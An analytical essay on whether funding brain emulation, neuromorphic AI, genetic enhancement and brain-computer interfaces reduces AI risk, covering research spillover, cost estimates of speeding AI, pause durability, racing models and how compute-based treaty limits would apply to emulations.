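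The workshop also considered building empathy and other social traits into AI, and modeling the brain more roughly than a full emulation would. The summary describes the work on social traits as faster and cheaper, and reports that supporters of rougher models say the same about those models. The group was already interested in neurotechnology, so its doubts about interfaces carry some weight. A funder who wants to reduce the risk from AI could leave most implant development to medical companies and pay for neglected work on implant security and on brain data for alignment.

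## How work on one route speeds up another

Brain recordings that help alignment researchers study human values could also help a company build more capable AI. Much of the work on the slower routes has this kind of spillover, where knowledge, tools or people from one route advance another. Some spillover is welcome. For example, *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that neuroscience for emulation could lead to better brain-computer interfaces much earlier than to emulation itself. But an emulation programme that mainly helped other people build dangerous machines would increase the risk, even if nobody ever emulated a person.

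### What the routes share

Eth mapped the technologies that lead to AI built from scratch, neuromorphic AI and brain emulation. All three need computing hardware, and the last two also need neuroscience. Neuromorphic AI needs general principles of how brains process information, while emulation needs much more detail. The map leaves out interfaces and enhancement, but they are easy to add.

| Input | Machine learning | Neuromorphic AI | Brain emulation | Interfaces | Enhancement |
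|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Essential | Essential | Essential, in huge amounts | Helps | Helps a little |
| Machine-learning methods | Essential | Helps | Helps trace and model neurons | Decodes signals | Helps predict traits from genes |
| Brain imaging | Little use so far | Helps | Essential | Helps | Little use |
| Computational neuroscience (mathematical models of the brain) | Little use so far | Essential | Essential | Helps | Little use |
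| Skilled people | Engineers | Engineers and neuroscientists | Neuroscientists, microscopists and engineers | Neuroscientists, surgeons and engineers | Geneticists and embryologists |

Neuromorphic AI and emulation overlap the most, which is unfortunate because Eth considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three designs he compares and emulation the safest. Genetic enhancement overlaps least with the other routes, so research on it should contribute little to AI, although some of the people it produced might contribute to AI research themselves.

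Eth is unsure whether more computing power would be good for safety. Emulation needs more of it than neuromorphic AI, so plentiful hardware would help emulation compete. But plentiful hardware could also make the first advanced AI systems more powerful or more numerous, and let developers find designs by brute force without understanding them.

People can also move between routes. Thomas Reardon worked on brain interfaces for Meta before founding Flourish, a company that wants to build AI using the brain's own algorithms, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026).

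### Partial emulations come first

The essay that calls emulation research net harmful does so because of what would happen before an emulation is finished. Its author thinks the end result, a faithful digital person, would be risky but probably worth having, given the danger from other AI.

Some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others, so laboratories will learn to reproduce some of what makes a brain capable long before they can reproduce a person. The essay counts even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial brain emulation, and describes the tools for making one as equally concerning. AI developers could use these early results, and they have more practice than anyone at turning such ideas into working systems.

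In the author's rough judgement, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be quite bad. If so, an emulation programme would do harm until it fully succeeded, and most programmes that made progress would stall in that range.

A laboratory might emulate a mouse's brain as practice for emulating a human's. The emulated mouse would be harmless, but another group could copy the model of its cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its learning, enlarge it many times and train it the way companies now train AI. The result might learn as well as a brain does but lack the human motives that were supposed to make emulation safe.

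Supporters of emulation can't easily reply that these parts would be useless to AI developers, because they expect emulated people to do something important that existing AI can't. If they're right, researchers would probably have parts of that ability running on a computer before they could emulate a whole person.

The essay considers several ways around the problem:

- **Secrecy:** one large project could keep everything to itself until it had a complete emulation. The author doubts that it could prevent leaks for that long.
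- **Copying without understanding:** a project could scan a brain and run the copy without studying how it works. In practice, researchers would need shortcuts such as general models of neurons, and a machine that could copy a whole brain could also copy a useful piece of one.
- **Leaving out learning:** a project could avoid studying how connections change. The author thinks an emulation that couldn't learn would be about as useful as a language model.

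Some readers were not convinced. One pointed out that developers can already inspect every signal inside a language model and still have no general theory of intelligence, so a complete brain model might not reveal one either. That is a good reply to the fear that scans would expose the brain's algorithms, but it doesn't apply to the group that enlarged the mouse cortex, because they wouldn't need to understand how the cortex works.

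The computing power required is a more serious obstacle for that group. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, compared copying a brain in full detail to simulating the 1972 video game Pong one transistor at a time, which even the fastest modern computers can't do at normal speed. A human-sized emulation might need 20,000 GPUs, so a greatly enlarged mouse cortex would be a poor investment until someone found a simpler version. Partial emulations are therefore most dangerous when researchers understand them well enough to simplify them.

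### Filling gaps with machine learning

Emulation researchers will probably never measure everything they need in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues propose filling the gaps by studying small animals thoroughly, learning how a neuron's shape and chemistry relate to its behaviour, and applying the results to larger brains. Another way is to adjust the unknown parts of a model until the whole model performs well, as researchers have already done with models of the fruit fly.

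The second method weakens the main safety argument for emulation, which is that a copy of a decent person will have that person's motives. Suppose researchers don't know how a human brain connects memories with guilt, so they insert a trainable component and adjust it until the emulation holds a sensible conversation and solves problems. Many versions of that component could pass those tests, and most would not reproduce the person's guilt. The emulation might seem normal at first, then become less like the person as the artificial component shaped what it learned.

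According to the essay, training the system to imitate recordings of the person would help but probably wouldn't be enough. A system can imitate someone fairly well without working the same way inside, and it may then behave differently from the person in a new situation. Usefulness is also much easier to measure than humanity. The more gaps a project fills this way, the more its product resembles neuromorphic AI, and the more AI developers can learn from it about combining brain data with ordinary training.

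### How much AI has taken from neuroscience

Historical evidence so far only modestly supports the fear of spillover. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) traces the brain's influence on machine learning from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early artificial neural network, to the convolutional networks that process images. But Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that the brain only loosely inspired AI researchers and that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience.

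*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo on emulation funding, classifies 20 major advances in AI. It finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the original idea of a neural network and convolutional networks. Five show a weak influence and 13 show none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some apparent influences are also doubtful. A learning method from 1988 closely resembles the way dopamine works in the brain, but neuroscientists did not report the resemblance until nearly a decade later.

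Neuroscience and AI have since moved further apart. The neuroscientist David Sussillo describes this divergence, and where the fields might meet again, in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). Others think AI still has much to learn from the brain. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* points to the brain's flexibility and its efficient use of data and energy.

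The startup Flourish is a large bet that studying the brain can speed up work on AI. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round more than ten times as large as a year's spending on brain emulation. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that the company is studying real neurons to build AI that would need only as much power as a laptop. According to InternetUA, Flourish is buying electron microscopes to examine cortical columns, small repeating units of the cortex, and expects its full programme to take seven to ten years. It is also designing a memory system based on the hippocampus that would let AI models keep learning while in use.

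An emulation programme that made brain imaging cheaper would also help Flourish. The essay accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to neuroscience not yet having had much to offer. If so, past experience is a poor guide to what would happen if emulation research began to succeed.

### The one-day estimate

The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AI forward by about a day. It reaches this figure by multiplying neuroscience's share of AI progress by the grant's share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending:

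0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The result doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If the same money is spread over more years, it makes up a smaller share of each year's neuroscience funding, but there are more years of AI progress for it to affect.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
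| How much earlier AI arrives | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3 percent is a judgement based on several weak clues. A generous count of past breakthroughs gives about 20 percent for the whole history of AI, 5 percent for the past 15 years and almost nothing for the past five. Spending suggests 2 percent or less, because AI research costs $100 billion to $200 billion a year, and AI companies should be eager to fund neuroscience if it contributed far more than its share of the budget. In the memo's estimate, zero is the most likely value, but the average is 3 percent to allow for surprises. The high figure would fit a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that saved AI five years, which averages one year saved per decade.

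The second fraction is also questionable. It assumes relevant neuroscience costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but the memo elsewhere cites $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. With that lower figure, the $100 million would be 20 percent of a year's spending and would bring AI forward by 2.2 days. The calculation also assumes emulation research is no more useful to AI developers than other relevant neuroscience. If it were ten times as useful, the central estimate would rise to about eight days.

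The memo estimates that $100 million would reduce existential risk by about 0.0003 percentage points. If a year of preparation reduces that risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed, then losing 0.8 days of preparation adds about 0.002 points, or seven times the benefit. These figures are too uncertain to show that the grant would do net harm, but they show that a funder can't ignore the lost time just because it is short.

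### How much spillover cancels the benefit

The danger of neuromorphic AI is easier to see in the race where the first arrival decides everything. In the earlier illustrative example, machine learning has an arrival rate of 0.10 a year and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Adding emulation, with a rate of 0.01 and a 5 percent risk, lowers the overall risk to 18.6 percent. Now suppose the emulation programme also creates neuromorphic AI, with a 30 percent risk and an arrival rate of n. In percent, the overall risk becomes

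(0.10 × 20 + 0.01 × 5 + 30n) / (0.11 + n)

This equals 20 percent, the risk with machine learning alone, when n is 0.015.

| Arrival rate of neuromorphic AI | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% |
| 0.005 | 19.1% |
| 0.010 | 19.6% |
| 0.015 | 20.0% |
| 0.030 | 21.1% |

In this example, emulation is 15 percentage points safer than machine learning, and neuromorphic AI is 10 points more dangerous. Neuromorphic AI would therefore have to be one and a half times as likely as emulation to cancel emulation's benefit. This means that when the programme produces the first arrival, it has to be an emulation at least 40 percent of the time for the programme not to add risk. If neuromorphic AI carried a 40 percent risk, the break-even rate would fall to 0.0075, and emulation's share would have to be at least 57 percent.

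A programme could easily miss these targets, because neuromorphic AI needs much less detail about the brain than emulation does. But only the neuromorphic AI that the programme adds should count against it. It isn't responsible for the risk from a system that Flourish would have built at the same time anyway.

Spillover can also speed up machine learning, which is harmful because it leaves less time to prepare. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, adding emulation in this example lowers the total risk only from 20 to 19.5 percent. That benefit disappears if the programme also shortens the average wait for machine learning from 10 years to about 9.4.

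At the memo's central rate of 0.8 days per $100 million, a $30 billion emulation programme would bring AI forward by between seven and eight months. The memo doesn't make this estimate itself, and the effect might not grow in proportion to the money. But the memo's reassuring estimate for a small grant doesn't apply to a human emulation, which might cost tens of billions of dollars.

### Wiring maps

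Some neuroscience may help alignment more than it helps developers build powerful AI. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) argues this about mapping the brain's wiring. The argument depends on a theory that the brain has two main kinds of parts. In this theory, the cortex and several other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits, including those behind hunger, loneliness and compassion.

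A wiring map would help much more with the deep circuits than with the cortex. In machine-learning terms, a map of the cortex mostly shows what a trained model has learned, and little about the algorithm that trained it. Neuroscientists also have a lot of data on the cortex already. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of unusual circuits that few people have studied, so a map would show researchers where to look.

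Byrnes wants researchers to understand those circuits well before they understand the cortex. Otherwise, developers could have a powerful brain-like learning system and no idea how to give it anything like compassion. Nearly all the neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning regions. In the later discussion of the essay, Byrnes estimated that researchers carefully describe about ten of the brain's few thousand specialised cell groups each year, so at that rate the work would take centuries.

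Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They note that the cubic-millimetre maps of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Mapping those structures might suggest better ways to design an AI's rewards than basing them on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Payne works at E11 Bio, which develops brain-mapping technology, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion.

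The essay's author was less sure about wiring maps than about full emulation, but still worried that publishing a map would help others build partial emulations. A whole-brain map would include the cortex too. Some evidence suggests that wiring might be more useful to AI developers than Byrnes expects. InternetUA mentions research that found the network in a fruit fly's nervous system to be ten times as efficient as a transformer.

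Byrnes nevertheless agreed with the essay's main claim, that a project aiming for a complete human emulation would produce dangerous abilities first. They still disagreed, largely about time. The author wants to delay AGI for as long as possible and doubts that anyone can reliably choose research that helps only alignment. Byrnes doubts that the world can delay AGI indefinitely, and would accept a small risk of speeding it up in exchange for a good chance of learning how to make it safe.

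Byrnes is more convincing about a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem than about an open-ended emulation programme. A map could still come too late. In 2023 he thought it was "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s, but by late 2026 nobody had finished mapping a mouse brain.

### Probes inside living brains

Eth recommends a different technology, nanoscale neural probes. These tiny devices could record activity inside and between neurons throughout a living brain, but they don't yet exist in the form he imagines. Eth thinks emulation will probably need them because so much happens inside individual cells. For example, neurons use about ten common chemical messengers and some 200 rarer ones.

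Neuromorphic AI could probably be built without the probes, because its designers need only general principles and can invent something else where they don't know how the brain does it. The probes should therefore help emulation more. They would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with machine learning, but Eth expects neuromorphic AI and emulation to arrive fairly close together, so a modest speedup is more likely to change which of those two comes first.

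Suppose, using invented dates, that neuromorphic AI would arrive ten years after advanced machine learning, and emulation three years after that. If probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by four years and emulation by eight, emulation would arrive a year before neuromorphic AI. Machine learning would still arrive first, five years before emulation, so the new order would matter mainly if something delayed machine learning.

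Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that automated scanning of preserved brains, together with experiments on neurons in dishes, could be enough for emulation without probes. If they are right, probes give emulation a smaller advantage than Eth expects.

Eth's proposal also conflicts with Byrnes's reasoning. Byrnes likes wiring maps partly because they are snapshots and don't show how the brain learns. Probes would record living circuits as they change, and those recordings are the data most likely to reveal the learning algorithms. Byrnes's concern is therefore a reason to be wary of probes in the cortex, even if emulation needs them.

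A funder could still judge neuroscience projects one at a time. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways brain research might help, and favors those that improve safety without drastically increasing what AI can do. Using neuroscientists' methods to examine an AI's inner workings fits that description fairly well. The paper also includes detailed brain simulations, many of which would count as partial emulations in the essay's terms.

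### AI as an accelerator

Examples of AI speeding up the slower routes are easier to find. Software has already removed much of the human work of tracing neurons. Khedkar, in *AI Tools Unravel Thoughts, Actions, and Neuronal Makeup*, describes how AI can search large amounts of data in seconds and guide experiments. AI also helps with brain-computer interfaces. Dina (2026), in *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*, reports on Hemispheric, whose six-billion-parameter model reads brain signals without surgery.

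Research combining AI and neuroscience is growing quickly. ETO, a project that tracks scientific publications, counts 2,868 such papers in English with American authors from 2019 to 2024. Over that period, annual output grew by 57 percent in the United States, 144 percent in China and 254 percent in India. However, *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) traced citations and found that AI-related work had spread through neuroscience only to a limited extent.

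AI might help geneticists find the DNA variants worth editing, but it would not shorten the roughly 25 years an enhanced child needs to become a researcher.

This help gives funders a reason to wait. The memo expects emulation work done before AGI to save little time afterwards, whenever AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in | Total emulation spending before then | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by $100 million |
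|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 8 days |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 9 days |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 9 days |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 3 days |

The field is too small to use a large sum quickly, since hiring and training people and building laboratories take years. The work that would save the most time, finding out how neurons change during learning, is also the least likely to succeed without advanced AI. Even a finished map of a mouse brain might later be useless if researchers had not recorded an important molecule.

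Waiting makes less sense for work that AI can't speed up. Neurons take months to mature in a dish, and doctors need years to learn whether an implant remains safe. Byrnes makes a similar argument for developing brain-mapping methods now, since even a basic map of the human brain's wiring might not be ready until 2040 or 2050.

AI won't necessarily help the safer routes more than the dangerous ones. An AI that worked out how neurons learn would speed up emulation, but a developer could use the same discovery in neuromorphic AI without waiting for anyone to scan a human brain. A funder worried about this could support slow work that reveals little about learning, such as mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem or testing the long-term safety of implants, and put off research into the cortex's learning rules.

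## Pauses, races and moves from one route to another

Slow, careful work on the safer routes will come too late if machine learning produces a superintelligence in the meantime. Many supporters of those routes therefore want governments to stop AI development first.

### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, but they write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that it would not protect against an AI breakthrough in 2028 or 2032. They argue that even if today's AI helped doctors to produce people far smarter than Einstein, an AI race would not leave those people the years or decades they would need. They also ask people who dislike enhancement to support an AI shutdown anyway and argue about enhancement afterwards.

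The pause would have to last about 35 years even if strong genetic methods were ready today, because enhanced children would need about 25 years to grow up and the research would take another ten. If the chance of the pause collapsing were the same every year, it would have to be just under 2 percent for the pause to have even odds of lasting that long. At 5 percent a year, the pause would last 35 years only about one time in six.

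Some proposed delays are shorter. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI companies more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By then, a child conceived in 2027 would be only about 12, and Schons's central date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, would still be years away. The delay would therefore mostly help ordinary alignment research, unless the AI still allowed during it greatly sped up the slower routes.

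In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that could last for decades. They work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They want the two countries to lead a global coalition, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

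### Going ahead without a pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He does want development to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

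A pause could also prolong the dangers that a safe superintelligence would remove. McAleese adds that if chips kept improving during a pause, a hardware overhang could build up, so developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended.

Enhancement takes a generation, which gives its supporters a different reason not to wait for a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares also want far more investment in enhancement now. They disagree with people like Benson-Tilsen mainly about how much that investment could achieve if AI development continues.

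That is a good argument for starting work on the slower routes, but a weak one for relying on them. Humanity hardly needs the hedge if Amodei is right that companies can build superintelligence safely. If he is wrong and development continues at close to its present speed, the slower routes won't be ready in time.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, proposes a course between a permanent shutdown and Amodei's slowdown in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants an immediate pause in research on AI capabilities, and then a serious attempt to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

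### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision.

If a company stops training one model for six weeks, its other research continues, so dangerous AI is delayed by less than six weeks. Lifland puts the median delay at only two to three days, though he thinks the calculation behind this figure slightly underestimates it.

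Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimates the delay for two earlier milestones.

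| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

Waiting before each new model gains more time than a single delay because it slows every round of a process in which AI helps build better AI. The gain is still modest, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm them.

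None of these measures comes close to the decades that enhancement needs. Three $100 million grants for emulation would shorten preparation time by about two to three days, if the 2026 memo on emulation funding is right that each would bring AI forward by 0.8 days.

### A pause that might collapse

The same memo considers a pause that would suit emulation much better. Governments would impose it after AI had become good enough to transform brain research but before anyone had built a superintelligence. Emulation would then take T months, which the memo sets at 12. The pause has a constant rate of collapse, h, so the chance that it still holds after t months is e^(−ht).

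Suppose that earlier funding lets emulation arrive Δ months sooner. It changes the outcome only if the pause collapses in those last Δ months. If the pause collapses earlier, emulation is too late with or without the funding, and if it collapses later, emulation is in time either way. The chance that the funding matters is therefore about

hΔe^(−hT)

For the nine days (0.3 months) that the memo expects an extra $100 million to save, the chances are:

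| Average length of the pause (1/h) | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that nine days make the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 months | 89% | 0.27% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.92% |
| 3.3 months | 3% | 0.25% |

The benefit is small if the pause is stable, because emulation has enough time anyway, or if it is very unstable, because the pause collapses too soon. The benefit is greatest when h = 1/T, so the average pause lasts as long as the work takes. The chance is then Δ/(eT), or 0.3/(2.718 × 12), which is about 0.9 percent.

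The memo treats 0.3 percent as more realistic, because the pause is unlikely to have the ideal length. It multiplies this by a 1 percent chance that emulations would be useful and that the world would agree to a pause, and then by a 10-percentage-point reduction in existential risk if emulations arrived in time. The result is 0.0003 percentage points, the very small benefit used in the earlier comparison.

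This model assumes that emulations help as soon as they arrive, but they would need time to do safety research. If they needed two years, the pause would have to last 36 months, and the peak would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

Other factors left out here could make the work more valuable. The largest difference that funding could make depends on the fraction of the time it saves. If governments paused AI before it could do much for brain research, emulation might take 20 years, and a large programme that saved two years could make a difference of up to about 4 percent. Early work on emulation looks most worthwhile in this case, but the pause would also have to be the most durable.

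The rate of collapse probably wouldn't be constant either. A treaty might be fragile at first and grow stronger as inspectors gained experience, or it might weaken as cheaper chips made cheating easier. The slower routes could also affect the rate. The hope of more capable scientists might make a long pause easier to accept, while an emulation project might make it harder to accept if a government feared its rival was about to gain millions of fast workers.

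### More teams, less caution

Pauses are hard to arrange because developers are competing. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of how competition affects caution. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a team regards a rival's success as being as bad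 as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With maximum enmity, the chances of disaster are:

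| Importance of ability | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 60% |

These figures show only the direction of the effect and are not forecasts. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because the risk matters to a team only if it wins, and it is less likely to win.

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows its own ability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (μ) at 6, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 2.1 percent risk with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. With μ at 1, however, the risk rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

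An emulation company that wants to reach superintelligence first counts as another team, even though it uses different technology. If one of three machine-learning companies switched to emulation, there would still be three teams. The model assumes that every team has the same prospects, so a small laboratory that is decades behind hardly counts as a competitor. It would make the leaders less careful only once it had a real chance of winning, which is also when it would become useful as a hedge.

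New routes could reduce the danger if they drew people and money away from machine learning, but their budgets are far too small to do this now.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring technologies where developers gain little by taking risks. Genetic enhancement fits this advice well, because skipping safety checks would not make a child grow up faster. Emulation fits it less well, because a team could save time by skipping animal tests or filling gaps in its model with trained components.

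A newer model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), explains why developers who would all like to stop may still keep going. In it, two companies profit from being ahead, but the risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on how far the leader has advanced. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, provided the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain limit. But both may carry on until disaster is certain if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is probably the kind of company that never stops.

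A pause depends on monitoring and trust, and additional routes make monitoring harder. For example, a company could visibly close its largest training project and move its best engineers to a brain-modelling laboratory. If a rival couldn't tell whether the laboratory was doing medical research or making a new attempt at superintelligence, it would have less reason to stop.

### When one mistaken group is enough

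Having many actors causes problems besides competition. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show that a group of people who all want the common good will act too often if any one of them can act alone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm.

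Suppose n groups each judge whether a project is a good idea, when in fact it is harmful. If each has an independent chance p of mistakenly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the project's true value is −1 and each group's judgement of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so p, the chance that any one group acts, is about 16 percent. The chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent with four groups and 82 percent with ten.

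The project might be an enlarged model of a mouse's cortex that most laboratories think is too dangerous to run. Every route that enables more laboratories to run it raises n. Reducing enmity would not help, since the laboratories in this example aren't competing. Sharing evidence might help, and so might a rule that no laboratory goes ahead on its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a similar example, each of four groups should act only if it estimates the project's value to be at least 1, rather than whenever its estimate is above zero.

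The same formula applies when every party has to agree. If a pause needs ten governments and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the pause has about a 40 percent chance of failing. Governments might therefore prefer a narrow treaty that covers only machine learning and offends fewer people, but such a treaty would leave the other routes open.

### Would limits on training cover an emulation?

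If governments banned more advanced machine learning, companies could move to other routes that remained legal. In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, OpenMind moves to brain emulation, which the ban does not cover.

Real rules could leave a similar gap, because many depend on how much computing power goes into training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) calls such thresholds an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk, and notes that proposed treaties generally set them lower than existing laws do. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers AI models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations.

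A faithful emulation would probably fall outside SB 53, because researchers would not train it on broad data. The European law defines AI more generally, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. An emulation might fit that definition, though the law's drafters did not have digital people in mind. Officials can also classify a model as a systemic risk for reasons other than its training.

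The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

The limit on chips would cover an emulation, which the limits on training might not. A human emulation might need 20,000 such chips, so it could run only where inspectors could see it. They would then have to decide how to classify it, because the treaty distinguishes between running existing AI systems and training new ones, and an emulation is neither. If regulators counted all the computing it used, the memo's figures imply that it would pass 10^24 operations in 12 to 39 days.

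| Route | Limits on training | Limit of 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Apply | Applies |
| Neuromorphic AI | Apply if engineers train it on a large scale | Applies unless it becomes very efficient |
| Brain emulation | Apply mainly to any trained components | Applies |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Rarely matter | Rarely matters |
| Cognitive enhancement | Do not apply | Does not apply |

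The most worrying gap in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is neuromorphic AI. They recognise that other methods might need much less computing power than today's, and that the agreement would not be robust if such methods succeeded. It would therefore also restrict research, starting with machine learning and extending to other kinds of AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Flourish's planned low-power AI might be one of the methods that need less computing power.

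A pause could also send many researchers to the other routes. Scher and colleagues want to restrict certain research, and they estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. If 1,000 of those people moved to emulation, the number working directly on it would at least triple. That might produce a useful emulation sooner, but the newcomers would also be the people best able to turn a partial emulation into dangerous AI.

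Banning emulation as well would close the gap but give up part of the hedge. A more selective treaty could allow brain scanning and work on small animals, but require approval before anyone ran a large brain-like system that could learn. The treaty would have to define such systems by their capabilities, because a limit on training would not cover a faithful copy of a brain and a limit on chips would not cover an efficient design.
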